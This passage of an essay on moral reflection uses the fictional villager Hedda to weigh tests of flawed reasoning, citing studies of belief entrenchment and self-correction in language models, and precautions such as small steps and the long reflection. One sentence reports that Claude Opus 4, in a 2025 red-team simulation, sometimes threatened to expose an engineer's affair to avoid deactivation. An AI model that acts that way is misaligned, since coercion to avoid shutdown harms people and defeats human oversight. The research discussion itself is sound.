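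This evidence covers one task and models from 2025 or earlier, and the language models that marked the questions agreed only moderately with human markers. The models also received feedback on which of their questions had failed, which Hedda doesn't get when she reflects alone. Twenty of her reflections might agree because they all contain the same mistake.

Two runs can also disagree without either being wrong, as when one Hedda ends up devoted to bees and another to mountain paths. A third may differ because she got tired and stopped early. When the runs disagree over outsiders, the useful next step is to find where they diverged.

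### Watch which way opinions move

Under the reflection principle, Hedda shouldn't be able to predict which way reasoning that she trusts will move her confidence.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this idea into a measurement. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its present value.) They record how confident a reasoner is in many claims before and after some reasoning. If b is the confidence before and Δb is the change, they fit the line

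Δb = Mb + c + error,

and M is the Martingale Score. For a rational reasoner it should be about zero. A positive score means that confidence tends to rise where it was already high and fall where it was low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Suppose M is 0.1 and the expected change is zero at a confidence of 0.5. A reasoner who starts at 0.8 will then gain 0.03 on average, and one who starts at 0.2 will lose 0.03. If the same thing happens at every step, a mild opinion of 0.6 will grow to about 0.76 after ten steps, without any new evidence.

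He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. The models forecast events listed on prediction sites, considered opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. They either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves. In some cases they had no special instructions, and in others they were told to think critically or to defend their first opinion. Another model read each piece of reasoning and estimated the confidence it expressed at every step. Its estimates correlated well with those of two human raters, who checked about twenty questions each.

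With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the forum's questions, many of which concern values. Across all the settings, instructions to think critically made almost no difference. Scores averaged 0.072 with them and 0.075 with no instructions. Debate helped most with forecasts, where 12 of the 18 scores were slightly negative and none was distinguishable from zero.

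Entrenchment was associated with less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. For step-by-step forecasts, settings with a Martingale Score near 0 had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, and settings with a Martingale Score of 0.04 had worse ones. He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show the same link for the conference papers. The forum's questions have no agreed answers to check against, so the study doesn't establish the link for the kind of question that matters to Hedda.

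Some of the apparent entrenchment may also come from how the models write. If a model's answer was fixed from the start but its text revealed it gradually, its confidence would appear to grow in a predictable direction even though that confidence had not changed.

Measurement error can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose Hedda's confidence in some claim is steady at 0.6, but she happens to write 0.7 in her diary in autumn. Her spring entry will probably be closer to 0.6, so she will seem to have backed away from her opinion. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that because of such errors, a perfectly rational reasoner will get a score of about

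−σ²/(v + σ²),

where v is the variance of her real confidence across claims and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. When they simulated a perfect reasoner and added errors of this kind, the score came out at −0.035 instead of 0. They corrected it by relating each change in confidence to the measurement taken one step earlier, because the error in that measurement has nothing to do with the errors in the two that make up the change. The corrected score was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

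Such errors can hide a trap while it is forming. If Hedda's real confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2 across claims and her diary entries are typically off by 0.05, a true score of 0.0625 will come out as exactly 0. For the same reason, He and colleagues may have underestimated entrenchment if the errors at different steps were independent, which they may not have been, because the same reader rated all the steps together.

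Akke and colleagues then applied the corrected measure to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they chose which chemistry and protein experiments to try next. These models changed their opinions too much in response to each batch of results, especially the first. The two studies are compatible because the entrenched models were mostly working over their own thoughts, while the ones that overreacted kept receiving new data. The second Hedda, who has stopped listening to outsiders, is more like the entrenched models.

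Even a perfect measurement of drift would miss her error if her beliefs had already settled. If her confidence that outsiders' pain counts equally is 0.05 in autumn and still 0.05 in spring, she shows no drift. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a language model's successive answers to a question, and notes that a model with this property will approach a final belief. That makes its answers easier to interpret, but a belief can settle at 0.05 whether or not the claim is true.

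Honest learning can also trigger an alarm. A physiologist who hears Hedda say that outsiders feel less pain can predict that a good textbook will change her mind. If someone tests her only on questions that people in the valley confidently get wrong, her confidence will fall wherever it was high, and she will seem to overreact. A fair test needs a wide range of questions, and the forecast of how her views will change should use only what she knew at the start.

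### Keep some cases back

When Hedda adjusts her principles and judgements until they match, the match is weak evidence that the principles are any good. She could learn more by testing them against judgements that played no part in the process. Before she starts reflecting, she could write down her judgements on thirty cases, seal ten of them in an envelope, and work only with the other twenty. At the end, she could apply her principles to the ten sealed cases and compare the verdicts with what she wrote.

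This can catch a theory that fits only because she changed everything that didn't agree with it, but ten cases are too few to do so reliably. Suppose a sound theory would match 80% of her sealed judgements and a poor one 60%, and she accepts any theory that matches at least 70%. With ten cases, she will reject the sound theory 12% of the time and accept the poor one 38% of the time. With forty, the figures fall to about 4% and 13%.

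The test cases also have to be kept out of the reflection they are meant to check. Akke and colleagues dropped one set of experiments from their main comparison because the models seemed to remember the results. Hedda can seal the pedlar's case in an envelope, but she can't stop thinking about him all winter, so the case may still influence her reflection.

A more serious problem is that she wrote the sealed judgements before she reflected. If six of the ten favour the discount, the discount view matches six and the equal view only four. If the equal view is correct, the test counts her improvement as a failure. She needs some cases where her upbringing is less likely to have distorted her judgement. For instance, she could imagine breaking her own leg on the far side of the pass, where she is the outsider. If her theory implies that the people there may walk past her, and she can't accept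 this, she has learned something that the valley's cases would not have shown her.

Developers of language models look for new cases in a similar way. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, compares training a model to the search for reflective equilibrium. The text that a model first learns from corresponds to raw moral opinions, people's rankings of its answers to considered judgements, and its learned behaviour to principles. Some developers also write a list of rules, called a constitution, which serves partly as a background theory. Brophy compares red teaming, in which testers invent situations to make a model misbehave, to stress-testing an equilibrium. In one such simulation in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid deactivation, which no one would have expected from its ordinary conversations.

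Brophy doesn't think the comparison is exact. The developers do the real reflecting, and they often treat the constitution as fixed, so when the model's behaviour clashes with it, they change the behaviour. In reflective equilibrium, either could be revised.

### Explain the result to the starting self

Before she reflects, Hedda could leave instructions for someone to describe her eventual conclusion to a person much like her present self. If that person is horrified, the reflection may have lost something. This test would catch the plan to divert the river. But like Yudkowsky's measure of distance and his Last Judge, it would miss an error she held before reflecting, such as the discount, and it would flag the first Hedda for giving that error up.

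The outcome also depends on who explains the theory. Suppose the second Hedda explains hers to twenty valley people who haven't reflected on it, and 18 accept it. The first Hedda then explains hers to another twenty, and 15 accept it. Most of the agreement then seems to come from hearing a good speaker, and the difference could easily be chance. So the starting self should hear the best case for at least two different results.

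Hiding the author's name may also help. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 open-source language models the same errors in the user's message and in the model's own unfinished answer. Tsui defined the "blind spot" as the relative drop in a model's correction rate when the errors seemed to be its own. The average drop was 64.5%. A model with this blind spot that corrected 80% of the user's errors would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own answer.

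The models were capable of correcting those errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, although the word contains no information about what is wrong. But Tsui had inserted these errors, and most were slips in arithmetic or logic. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

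Hedda might therefore notice the gap between "help neighbours first" and "outsiders' injuries matter less" if she read it in a stranger's essay. She is less likely to notice that the stranger was wrong to distrust outsiders, because she would have made the same judgement.

### Change one cause at a time

Another check is to list everything that could have influenced the conclusion, change each item in turn, and see whether the conclusion changes. The list might include the flood, the rule about interested parties, the elders' praise, what outsiders said and who built the road. A conclusion fails the check if it depends on something that shouldn't matter or doesn't depend on something that should. The second Hedda fails in both ways, because her view depended on the flood and no longer depends on anything outsiders tell her.

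Akke and colleagues audited their models by replacing the names of chemicals with labels, then removing all mention of chemistry. The models overreacted to new results in every version. They also tended to choose experiments very similar to those on the list of past results. When the researchers removed the list but let the models use a statistical tool that had learned from the same results, the models became more likely to try unfamiliar options, so the list was part of the cause. It was unclear whether the models found better experiments without the list, so the audit explained their behaviour but did not show which behaviour was best.

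A test can easily change the wrong thing. An earlier study by other researchers shuffled the results of past experiments and found that models made much the same choices, which suggested that the models ignored feedback. Akke and colleagues argue that the models may instead have been staying close to the experiments on the list, which remain the same when only the results are shuffled.

Changing one cause at a time also misses conclusions that more than one cause could sustain alone. Suppose either the elders' praise or the company of her neighbours would be enough to sustain Hedda's view. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so both look harmless. Only removing both would show that her view depends on the valley's approval. With ten possible causes, there are 45 pairs to test and 1,023 combinations in all.

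A good reason is also a cause, so changing it should change the conclusion. The first Hedda gave up a false belief because of what she read about nerves, and it is no criticism of her that she would have kept it if she had read something else. As with debunking explanations, the auditor has to separate causes that ought to matter from those that ought not to. The second Hedda would wrongly count the outsiders' testimony among the causes that ought not to matter.

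### Look for what the reasoning leaves out

Sometimes a set of views fits together because someone has removed whatever didn't fit. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) calls this pathological coherence. The paper draws on Elgin's account of understanding to discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Its questions for reviewers are easy to apply to Hedda.

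They tell reviewers to look for awkward facts that the argument excludes, such as Hedda's memory of the pedlar, which she has set aside. They also ask whether the argument becomes coherent only by narrowing its subject, as Hedda's does when she considers what is fair among the valley's people and forgets the people on the road. Reviewers should check whether it represents dissenting views or glosses over them, and whether it takes other explanations seriously. They should be suspicious if it explains away every anomaly too easily. When outsiders protest, Hedda takes this as a further sign that they have something to gain.

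Another of their warning signs is a doubt that someone admits but then ignores in the conclusion. Suppose Hedda's argument needs five premises, and she admits that each is only 80% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. If she is still 90% sure of the conclusion and has no other argument for it, her admitted doubts have had no effect.

Barrett and colleagues also propose that a reviewer who feels vaguely uneasy about an argument should search for a specific cause, such as an unexamined assumption. The reviewer then files a formal objection if the unease remains, or records how it was resolved. The second Hedda treated her feeling about the pedlar as noise because it was faint. Under this procedure, she would have had to find its cause before discarding it.

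She could make the search easier by keeping a list of everything she discards. A lopsided list would not show that she is wrong, even if it would rarely arise by chance. Suppose eleven of twelve discarded considerations counted against her conclusion. If she were equally likely to discard considerations on either side, at least eleven would count against it only about 0.3% of the time. But someone who is right will also have a lopsided list, because most of the bad arguments she meets will be on the other side. An abolitionist, for example, will have rejected far more arguments for slavery than against it. Hedda would learn more by checking whether she kept anything that fails the test she used to discard the rest, as she did with her neighbours' testimony.

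The check works only if some trace of the missing material survives. If nobody in the valley ever wrote down who built the road, a reviewer who reads only the valley's records won't notice the gap. There is also little evidence yet of how well these questions work. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two examples, one about a fictional robotics company and the other about a published argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. Both trials examined whether people could apply the method, but didn't measure how often people using it spot a bad argument or wrongly reject a good one.

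### Both Heddas under examination

Suppose that outsiders' pain really does count equally, so that the first Hedda is right and the second is trapped. A good set of tests would raise more alarms about the second:

| Test | Second Hedda, who keeps the discount | First Hedda, who gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the reflection in other orders | Alarm: some orders lead to equality | Alarm: some orders lead to the discount |
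| Look for predictable drift | Alarm only while her views are hardening | Usually none, but learning may look like overreaction |
| Try sealed cases from the valley | Passes most of them | Fails most of them |
| Try cases in which she is the outsider | Fails | Passes |
| Explain the result to the starting self | Accepted | Probably rejected |
| Change the causes | Alarm: the flood matters and testimony doesn't | Alarm: it matters whom she met first |
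| Look for exclusions | Alarm: the pedlar, the road and the outsiders' testimony | Little alarm, if she also heard the elders out |

The sealed valley cases and the starting self both favour the wrong Hedda. Repeating the reflection shows that order matters but does not distinguish between the two Heddas. The best evidence for telling them apart comes from the search for exclusions, the cases that put Hedda on the wrong side of the pass, and the finding that nothing outsiders say can now change the second Hedda's mind. This assumes that whoever runs the tests counts outsiders' testimony as evidence. If the elders ran them, they might report that the first Hedda had excluded her ancestors' wisdom and that the second had been right to ignore special pleading.

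### Which standards are independent enough?

Passing several tests is strong evidence that a reflection went well only if one test can catch an error that another misses. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Hedda's reflection went wrong, and each of six tests raises an alarm for 80% of bad reflections and 10% of good ones. If the tests are independent and she passes all six, the chance that her reflection went wrong falls to about 1 in 19,000. Now suppose that half of all bad reflections also corrupt the standard the tests rely on, so that they pass every test, while the tests work as before on the rest. After six passes, the chance that hers went wrong is still 29%.

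A standard is independent of a suspected error if the error would not make the standard more likely to approve the result. Daniels wanted background theories to have support of their own for a similar reason, and Brophy points out that a model's constitution usually lacks such support because it comes from the same developers who train the model. Independence is relative to a particular error. The elders are a good check on Hedda's beliefs about thin ice, since the valley's attitude to outsiders would not distort what they know about it.

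She can check her view of outsiders against a few standards that her upbringing probably did not alter. She can tell whether she applies a rule evenly. She can look for the road builders' marks on the stones. She knows from her own injuries, not from the elders, what it is like to be hurt and frightened. None of these settles how much an outsider's pain matters, but each can expose a fault in the reasoning that led her to discount it.

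The outsiders are also a useful check, even though they may exaggerate. A biased check can still work if its bias has a different source from the suspected error. If outsiders and elders, who are inclined to disagree, both say that a man with a broken leg dies on the pass within two nights, Hedda has good reason to believe it.

Hedda can choose a check this way only if she already suspects that the valley gave her the error, and the second Hedda doesn't suspect it. A check would be even harder to find if every human gave animals' pain too little weight. Hedda could study animals' nerves and watch how they behave when hurt, but she couldn't ask anyone who had grown up without the bias how much animals' pain should count.

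## What can an agent do about errors it cannot detect?

Someone who can't tell whether her reflection has gone wrong can still make a mistake less damaging or easier to undo. She can change in small steps, protect some of her convictions from revision, keep rejected views open to reconsideration, avoid irreversible acts, or wait. All of these precautions have drawbacks, and some can preserve the mistake.

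### Small steps

A brainwashed person may approve of his brainwashing, so an idealised self's approval of the process that produced it is little evidence that the process was sound. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values*, a reader, probably the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, suggested a stricter test, in which a person makes one small improvement at a time and each improved self decides on the next. For example, someone frightened and exhausted might first get to safety and sleep, and only then choose what to read.

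*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) had outlined a more ambitious proposal. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out the right goal instead of giving it the goal directly. Christiano thought his version avoided obviously terrible results but didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

The reader also made only modest claims for small steps. He expected them to help with the most urgent and obvious problems, such as the risk of extinction, and then to become much less useful. He added that even a simple improvement favours some values over others. If Hedda trained herself to be calmer, she might follow arguments better but feel less pity for people like the pedlar.

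Small steps are a good defence against sudden corruption. An altruist who learns that a novel would make him an egoist can see how large the change is and refuse to read the book. But he might accept ten novels that each made him slightly more selfish, especially if he chose each one after the previous one had changed his values.

### Why approving every step isn't enough

In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) describes how his own extrapolation might go wrong this way. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly impartial between humans and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why animals should count for less, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 finds sentience hard to define and extends his concern to every living thing. Armstrong 5 considers viruses and concludes that the boundary of life is unclear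 too, so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art. Armstrong 6 reasons that anything can be beautiful to the right beholder, and values everything. Armstrong 7 notices that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to wipe out all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Each Armstrong chooses the next change, but Armstrong 1 would be appalled by the result. Small changes add up, and each later Armstrong judges the next one by values that have already shifted. Suppose Hedda cares about dealing honestly with outsiders, and each winter she accepts an argument that removes 5% of her remaining concern. After fifty winters she has 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of her original concern. If her original self would tolerate a total loss of 30%, she would have objected in the seventh winter. But the Hedda who decides that winter has already lost about a quarter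 of her concern and regards that as normal.

Several readers replied that Armstrong's steps are badly reasoned, because a blurred boundary between living and non-living things doesn't show that they matter equally. They said a more intelligent Armstrong 5 should notice this. Armstrong answered that the example was only an illustration, and that unconvinced readers could substitute a different kind of drift. Better reasoning would stop the drift where a step contains a fallacy, but some steps might be changes in what the agent cares about, without any fallacy.

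It is also hard to say where the sequence should have stopped. Yudkowsky imagined showing it to a young AI as an example of what to avoid, and the AI asking him which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. One reader chose the very first step, because "more altruism" was too vague to be safe. Another chose the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them. A third joked that he would ask the AI to make him smart enough to answer, and the AI would ask which ways of making him smarter were safe.

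Armstrong's own answer was that his initial values should win whenever they conflict badly with the extrapolated ones. One way to do this is to judge each change of values by its foreseeable consequences, and refuse it if the starting self dislikes them. The reader who described this option also pointed out that a committed racist would then never accept the changes that would cure him, so the problem of letting the past veto the future would recur within one person.

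As a compromise, that reader suggested limiting extrapolation to two or three steps beyond the present self, and allowing the limit to change later if the extrapolated self approved. This would slow the drift, but the chain continues if the self three steps away can extend the limit by another three. If only the starting self can extend it, she regains her veto.

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, objected to giving the starting self this power. He imagined an eighteenth-century man who refuses to give Black people rights because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. Gloor argued that Armstrong 1 should have no vote on the final result until he has gone through the arguments, since his own values may have implications that he would find even more absurd. That seems right about the eighteenth-century man, but going through the arguments may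 also change a person for the worse. Waiting would then replace an uninformed judgement with one that may be a product of the corruption it is supposed to detect.

### Which convictions to protect

Gloor later described this choice more generally. He divides a reflection procedure into an environment (the resources available to the person reflecting) and a strategy (how she uses them). In his favourite environment, she lives somewhere comfortable, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI to advise her. She can run experiments on simulated copies of herself, for instance to learn what she would have valued if she had read the same philosophers in a different order. She can also let one of the copies choose her final values.

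Strategies for reflection range from conservative to open-minded. A person with a conservative strategy has convictions, which Gloor defines as opinions she protects from drift. At the extreme, she has made up her mind about everything and has nothing to gain from reflection. A person with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible before committing herself. Most people fall somewhere in between, with convictions about some questions and none about others.

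A conservative strategy is dangerous because it protects errors as effectively as good values. Open-minded reflection has more varied dangers. A person might begin an experiment on different kinds of pleasure and spend centuries enjoying it. She might taste a sweet so delicious that she gives up her other values to eat more of it, and feel as though an argument had persuaded her. The AI's choice of words might influence her even if its designers meant it to be neutral. She might find the experience so strange that she commits to some set of values just to be finished, or she might never feel ready to commit.

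The environment can also remove something she needs. Gloor points out that people often devote themselves to a cause out of desperation about the state of the world, whereas in his mansion the outside world is on pause and nobody needs rescuing. This could make Hedda's thinking calmer and fairer. But she would never meet an injured outsider there, and she might come to treat the question of his pain as an interesting puzzle.

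Whether open-minded reflection is worth the risk depends on how many of an agent's convictions are already correct and how likely reflection is to correct or corrupt each one. Suppose Hedda has ten convictions, and reflection has a 60% chance of correcting each mistaken one and a 20% chance of corrupting each correct one. If nine are correct at the start, she can expect to end with 9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 7.8 correct ones, so she would do better to protect them all. If only five are correct, she can expect to end with 7 and should open them all to revision. At these rates, she should expect reflection to help only if fewer than 75% of her convictions are correct at the start.

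Ideally she would protect the nine correct convictions and reconsider the other one, but she doesn't know which one is wrong. She also has to estimate how many are correct, and she will probably use her convictions to do so. If she learned in the valley that its morals are excellent, she will conclude that she should protect all her convictions, including what she learned there about outsiders.

Gloor doesn't think either end of the range is better in general. He argues that even open-minded people can't avoid judgement altogether, because setting up the environment already requires many decisions about whom to include, what to read and which experiments to trust. A person who can be trusted with those decisions may also be competent to form some moral convictions before she starts. She may even be more competent at that, since people have more experience of ordinary moral questions than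 of designing virtual worlds.

He suggests that one good reason to form a conviction early is fear that reflection would corrupt a view too important to risk. The second Hedda could use this reason to protect her loyalty to the valley from the outsiders' pleading. Another, more demanding reason is that a person can't help being convinced, even though she understands the rival views well enough to describe them as their supporters would. An abolitionist who had studied the slaveholders' arguments could probably meet this condition. Hedda could check whether she meets it by stating the outsiders' case to some of them and asking whether they recognise it.

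### Keeping rejected views alive

Hedda might instead act on her present conclusion while preserving rival views. One method is a moral parliament like the one Bostrom suggested. She gives each view seats in proportion to her confidence in it, and imagines the delegates bargaining over what she should do.

Suppose the view that everyone's pain counts equally gets 10% of the seats. If the delegates voted on each question separately, it would always lose. If they can bargain, its delegates can give way on festivals and inheritance, which matter little to them, in return for the majority's agreement to help injured outsiders. The majority may agree, since helping takes Hedda only an afternoon. She would then help the man on the road before changing her mind about him, and she might learn something from talking to him.

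Carlsmith complains that people who recommend such parliaments rarely explain how they would work. He doubts that anyone could identify the best voting rules without already making value judgements. But he doesn't conclude that all rules are equally good, because delegates who can't agree on a rule may still unanimously reject one under which everybody loses.

A parliament can also take nearly all the seats away from views that criticise it. If Hedda reallocates the seats each winter and her rule about interested parties halves the equal view's share each time, that share will fall from 10% to about 0.01% in ten winters. She could prevent this by guaranteeing every view 5% of the seats, but this would also protect the view that outsiders' pain doesn't count at all. With twenty views, the guarantees would take up every seat, so nothing she learned could change the balance.

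An agent can also have someone else reflect separately. Carlsmith imagines copies of himself exploring strange ideas while other copies watch for signs that an explorer's thinking is going wrong. One reader proposed locking the explorers in a room and reading their conclusions only if they passed a lie-detector test while saying that they had found no dangerous ideas. The test would catch an explorer who wanted to deceive the others, but not one who had come to sincerely believe that a dangerous idea was a discovery.

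Hedda could ask a cousin to think about outsiders all winter without adopting her rule about interested parties. They should agree beforehand to reopen the question if they disagree in the spring, because by then each may think the other has been fooled.

These methods raise the chance of escaping an error, and in the earlier model of lost values, a higher chance of escape meant reaching the right answer sooner. But that model assumed that nobody loses the right answer after finding it, and a person who never rules out any alternative might lose it.

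Suppose that in each round Hedda has a chance x of leaving the mistaken view for the correct one, and a chance y of going back. In the long run, the share of her time that she spends in error is

y/(x + y).

Suppose that in each round she has a 0.002 chance (x) of correcting a mistaken view and a 0.001 chance (y) of abandoning the correct one. In the long run, she is mistaken a third of the time. If keeping both views under consideration makes each change ten times more likely, she corrects an error after 50 rounds on average instead of 500, but she keeps the correct view for only 100 rounds instead of 1,000, and she is still mistaken a third of the time. Openness reduces that share only if it raises x by a larger factor than y. Staying in contact with the outsiders might do this, since they know relevant things that people in the valley don't. Rereading the arguments on both sides every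 winter might only make her change her mind more often.

### Acts that someone can undo

If the valley wants to divert the river, it could build a timber dam that is easy to remove instead of a permanent stone one. Suppose the timber dam costs 100 more over its lifetime. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the dam wrongs the outsiders, that the valley would have an even chance of recognising it if so, and that removing the dam would then be worth 1,000. Being able to remove the dam is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 100 on average, which equals the extra cost.

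If the valley's standards are so closed that its people would have only a 2% chance of recognising the wrong, being able to remove the dam is worth just 4. The people who most need reversibility therefore benefit least from it, unless somebody outside the trap can also remove the dam. Reversibility may still help their grandchildren, who could have different standards.

A preference for reversible acts can also lead people to assume, wrongly, that doing nothing is reversible. Walking past the man on the road is harder for Hedda to reverse than helping him, even though it may seem to keep her options open. If she helps him and later decides that she needn't have, she has lost only an afternoon.

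### Waiting for ten thousand years

The most ambitious form of caution is the long reflection, a proposal by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its destruction to almost nothing, then avoid irreversible decisions, such as how to settle the galaxy, while it worked out what was worth doing. MacAskill has suggested that ten billion people might debate this for 10,000 years. If humanity could last a billion years, that would be only 0.001% of its lifespan.

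In addition to debate, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) calls for different societies to try different ways of living. He favours fairly free migration between them, because where people choose to move is some evidence of which society is better. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power, and try to stop any single culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest.

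Extra time would help against errors that come from haste. If the valley had a 0.1% chance each year of outgrowing its view of outsiders, it would almost certainly do so at least once in 10,000 years. But it could also slip back, and the outcome depends on which view people hold when the reflection ends. In the model with chances x and y, the probability that they are in error at that point settles at y/(x + y), however long they wait. Extra time helps much more if people tend to keep what they have learned. It doesn't help at all if the valley's standards rule out correction altogether.

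One critic argues that the long reflection could make people worse at thinking. People who misunderstand the world do badly in war and trade, and engineering trains people to follow an argument carefully. If a society limits growth and expansion, ideas may spread because they are enjoyable, signal loyalty or let believers punish doubters. Without growth, one person's gain also tends to be another's loss, so people have more reason to make moral arguments for getting a larger share. The critic accepts that the proposal doesn't clearly forbid economic growth, but thinks future generations might interpret it that way.

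These pressures test beliefs about crops and bridges much better than beliefs about whose pain matters, and war rewards many qualities besides moral insight. The critic replies that some moral questions depend on facts, such as what happens when people can make their own choices, and that habits of careful thought carry over from engineering to ethics. This is plausible, but it is a stronger argument for keeping people in touch with practical problems than for settling the galaxy quickly.

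The critic also doubts that migration is a reliable guide. A society might be pleasant to live in because it takes resources from its neighbours. If the valley grew rich from its diverted river, people would want to move there, and their arrival would seem to show that the valley had the better morals.

Keeping the peace for so long might also require a great deal of force. MacAskill concedes that rules might be needed to stop any one country from becoming too populous. The critic points out that a popular country might then have to close its borders, or even expel people, and that limits on births would be hard to enforce without atrocities. Somebody would also have to stop any group from leaving for the stars early. An institution with that much power could impose its own mistakes on everyone. If there were a 1% chance each century that people who would end the reflection and enforce their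 own values took control of it, the chance of this happening within 10,000 years would be about 63%.

The critic would prefer reflection to take place alongside growth and expansion. Owen Cotton-Barratt also doubts that reflection has to be a separate phase, since new questions may keep arising far into the future. Reflecting during expansion avoids having to hold everyone back, but some early decisions might be impossible to reverse by the time anyone saw what was wrong with them.

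### Choosing precautions before anyone suspects an error

No single precaution covers every kind of trap, and some of them work against one another. For example, a veto for the starting self limits drift by giving up some of the benefits of an open mind:

| Precaution | Most useful against | Little use against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Sudden corruption | Slow drift | Large improvements take longer |
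| A veto for the starting self | Slow drift | Errors she already has | It blocks some moral progress |
| An open-minded strategy | Errors from upbringing | Corrupting influences | Good values may be lost |
| Keeping rejected views alive | Dismissing a view too early | Errors that every surviving view shares | Bad views survive too |
| Reversible acts | Mistakes that someone will recognise | Mistakes that nobody will recognise | Some benefits are lost or delayed |
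| A long delay | Haste | Standards that exclude correction | Stagnation, coercion and continuing harm |

The choice depends on which error seems more likely. Someone with broadly decent values who is about to change drastically should worry most that the change will corrupt them, and has good reason to take small steps and protect some convictions. Someone from a place like the valley should worry more that her existing beliefs are wrong. She has more to gain from keeping an open mind and listening to people who disagree with her, though she is less likely to realise it.

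The precautions therefore have a better chance if people adopt them for some other reason, before an error makes them necessary. Suppose the valley's families distrust one another over land, so they agree to let a judge from over the pass hear any serious dispute and to keep a public record of the losing side's arguments. Nobody in the valley intends this to help outsiders. But when an outsider with a badly healed leg asks for compensation, a judge who didn't grow up in the valley is already available to hear him, and even if he loses, his case goes into the record, where Hedda can read it.
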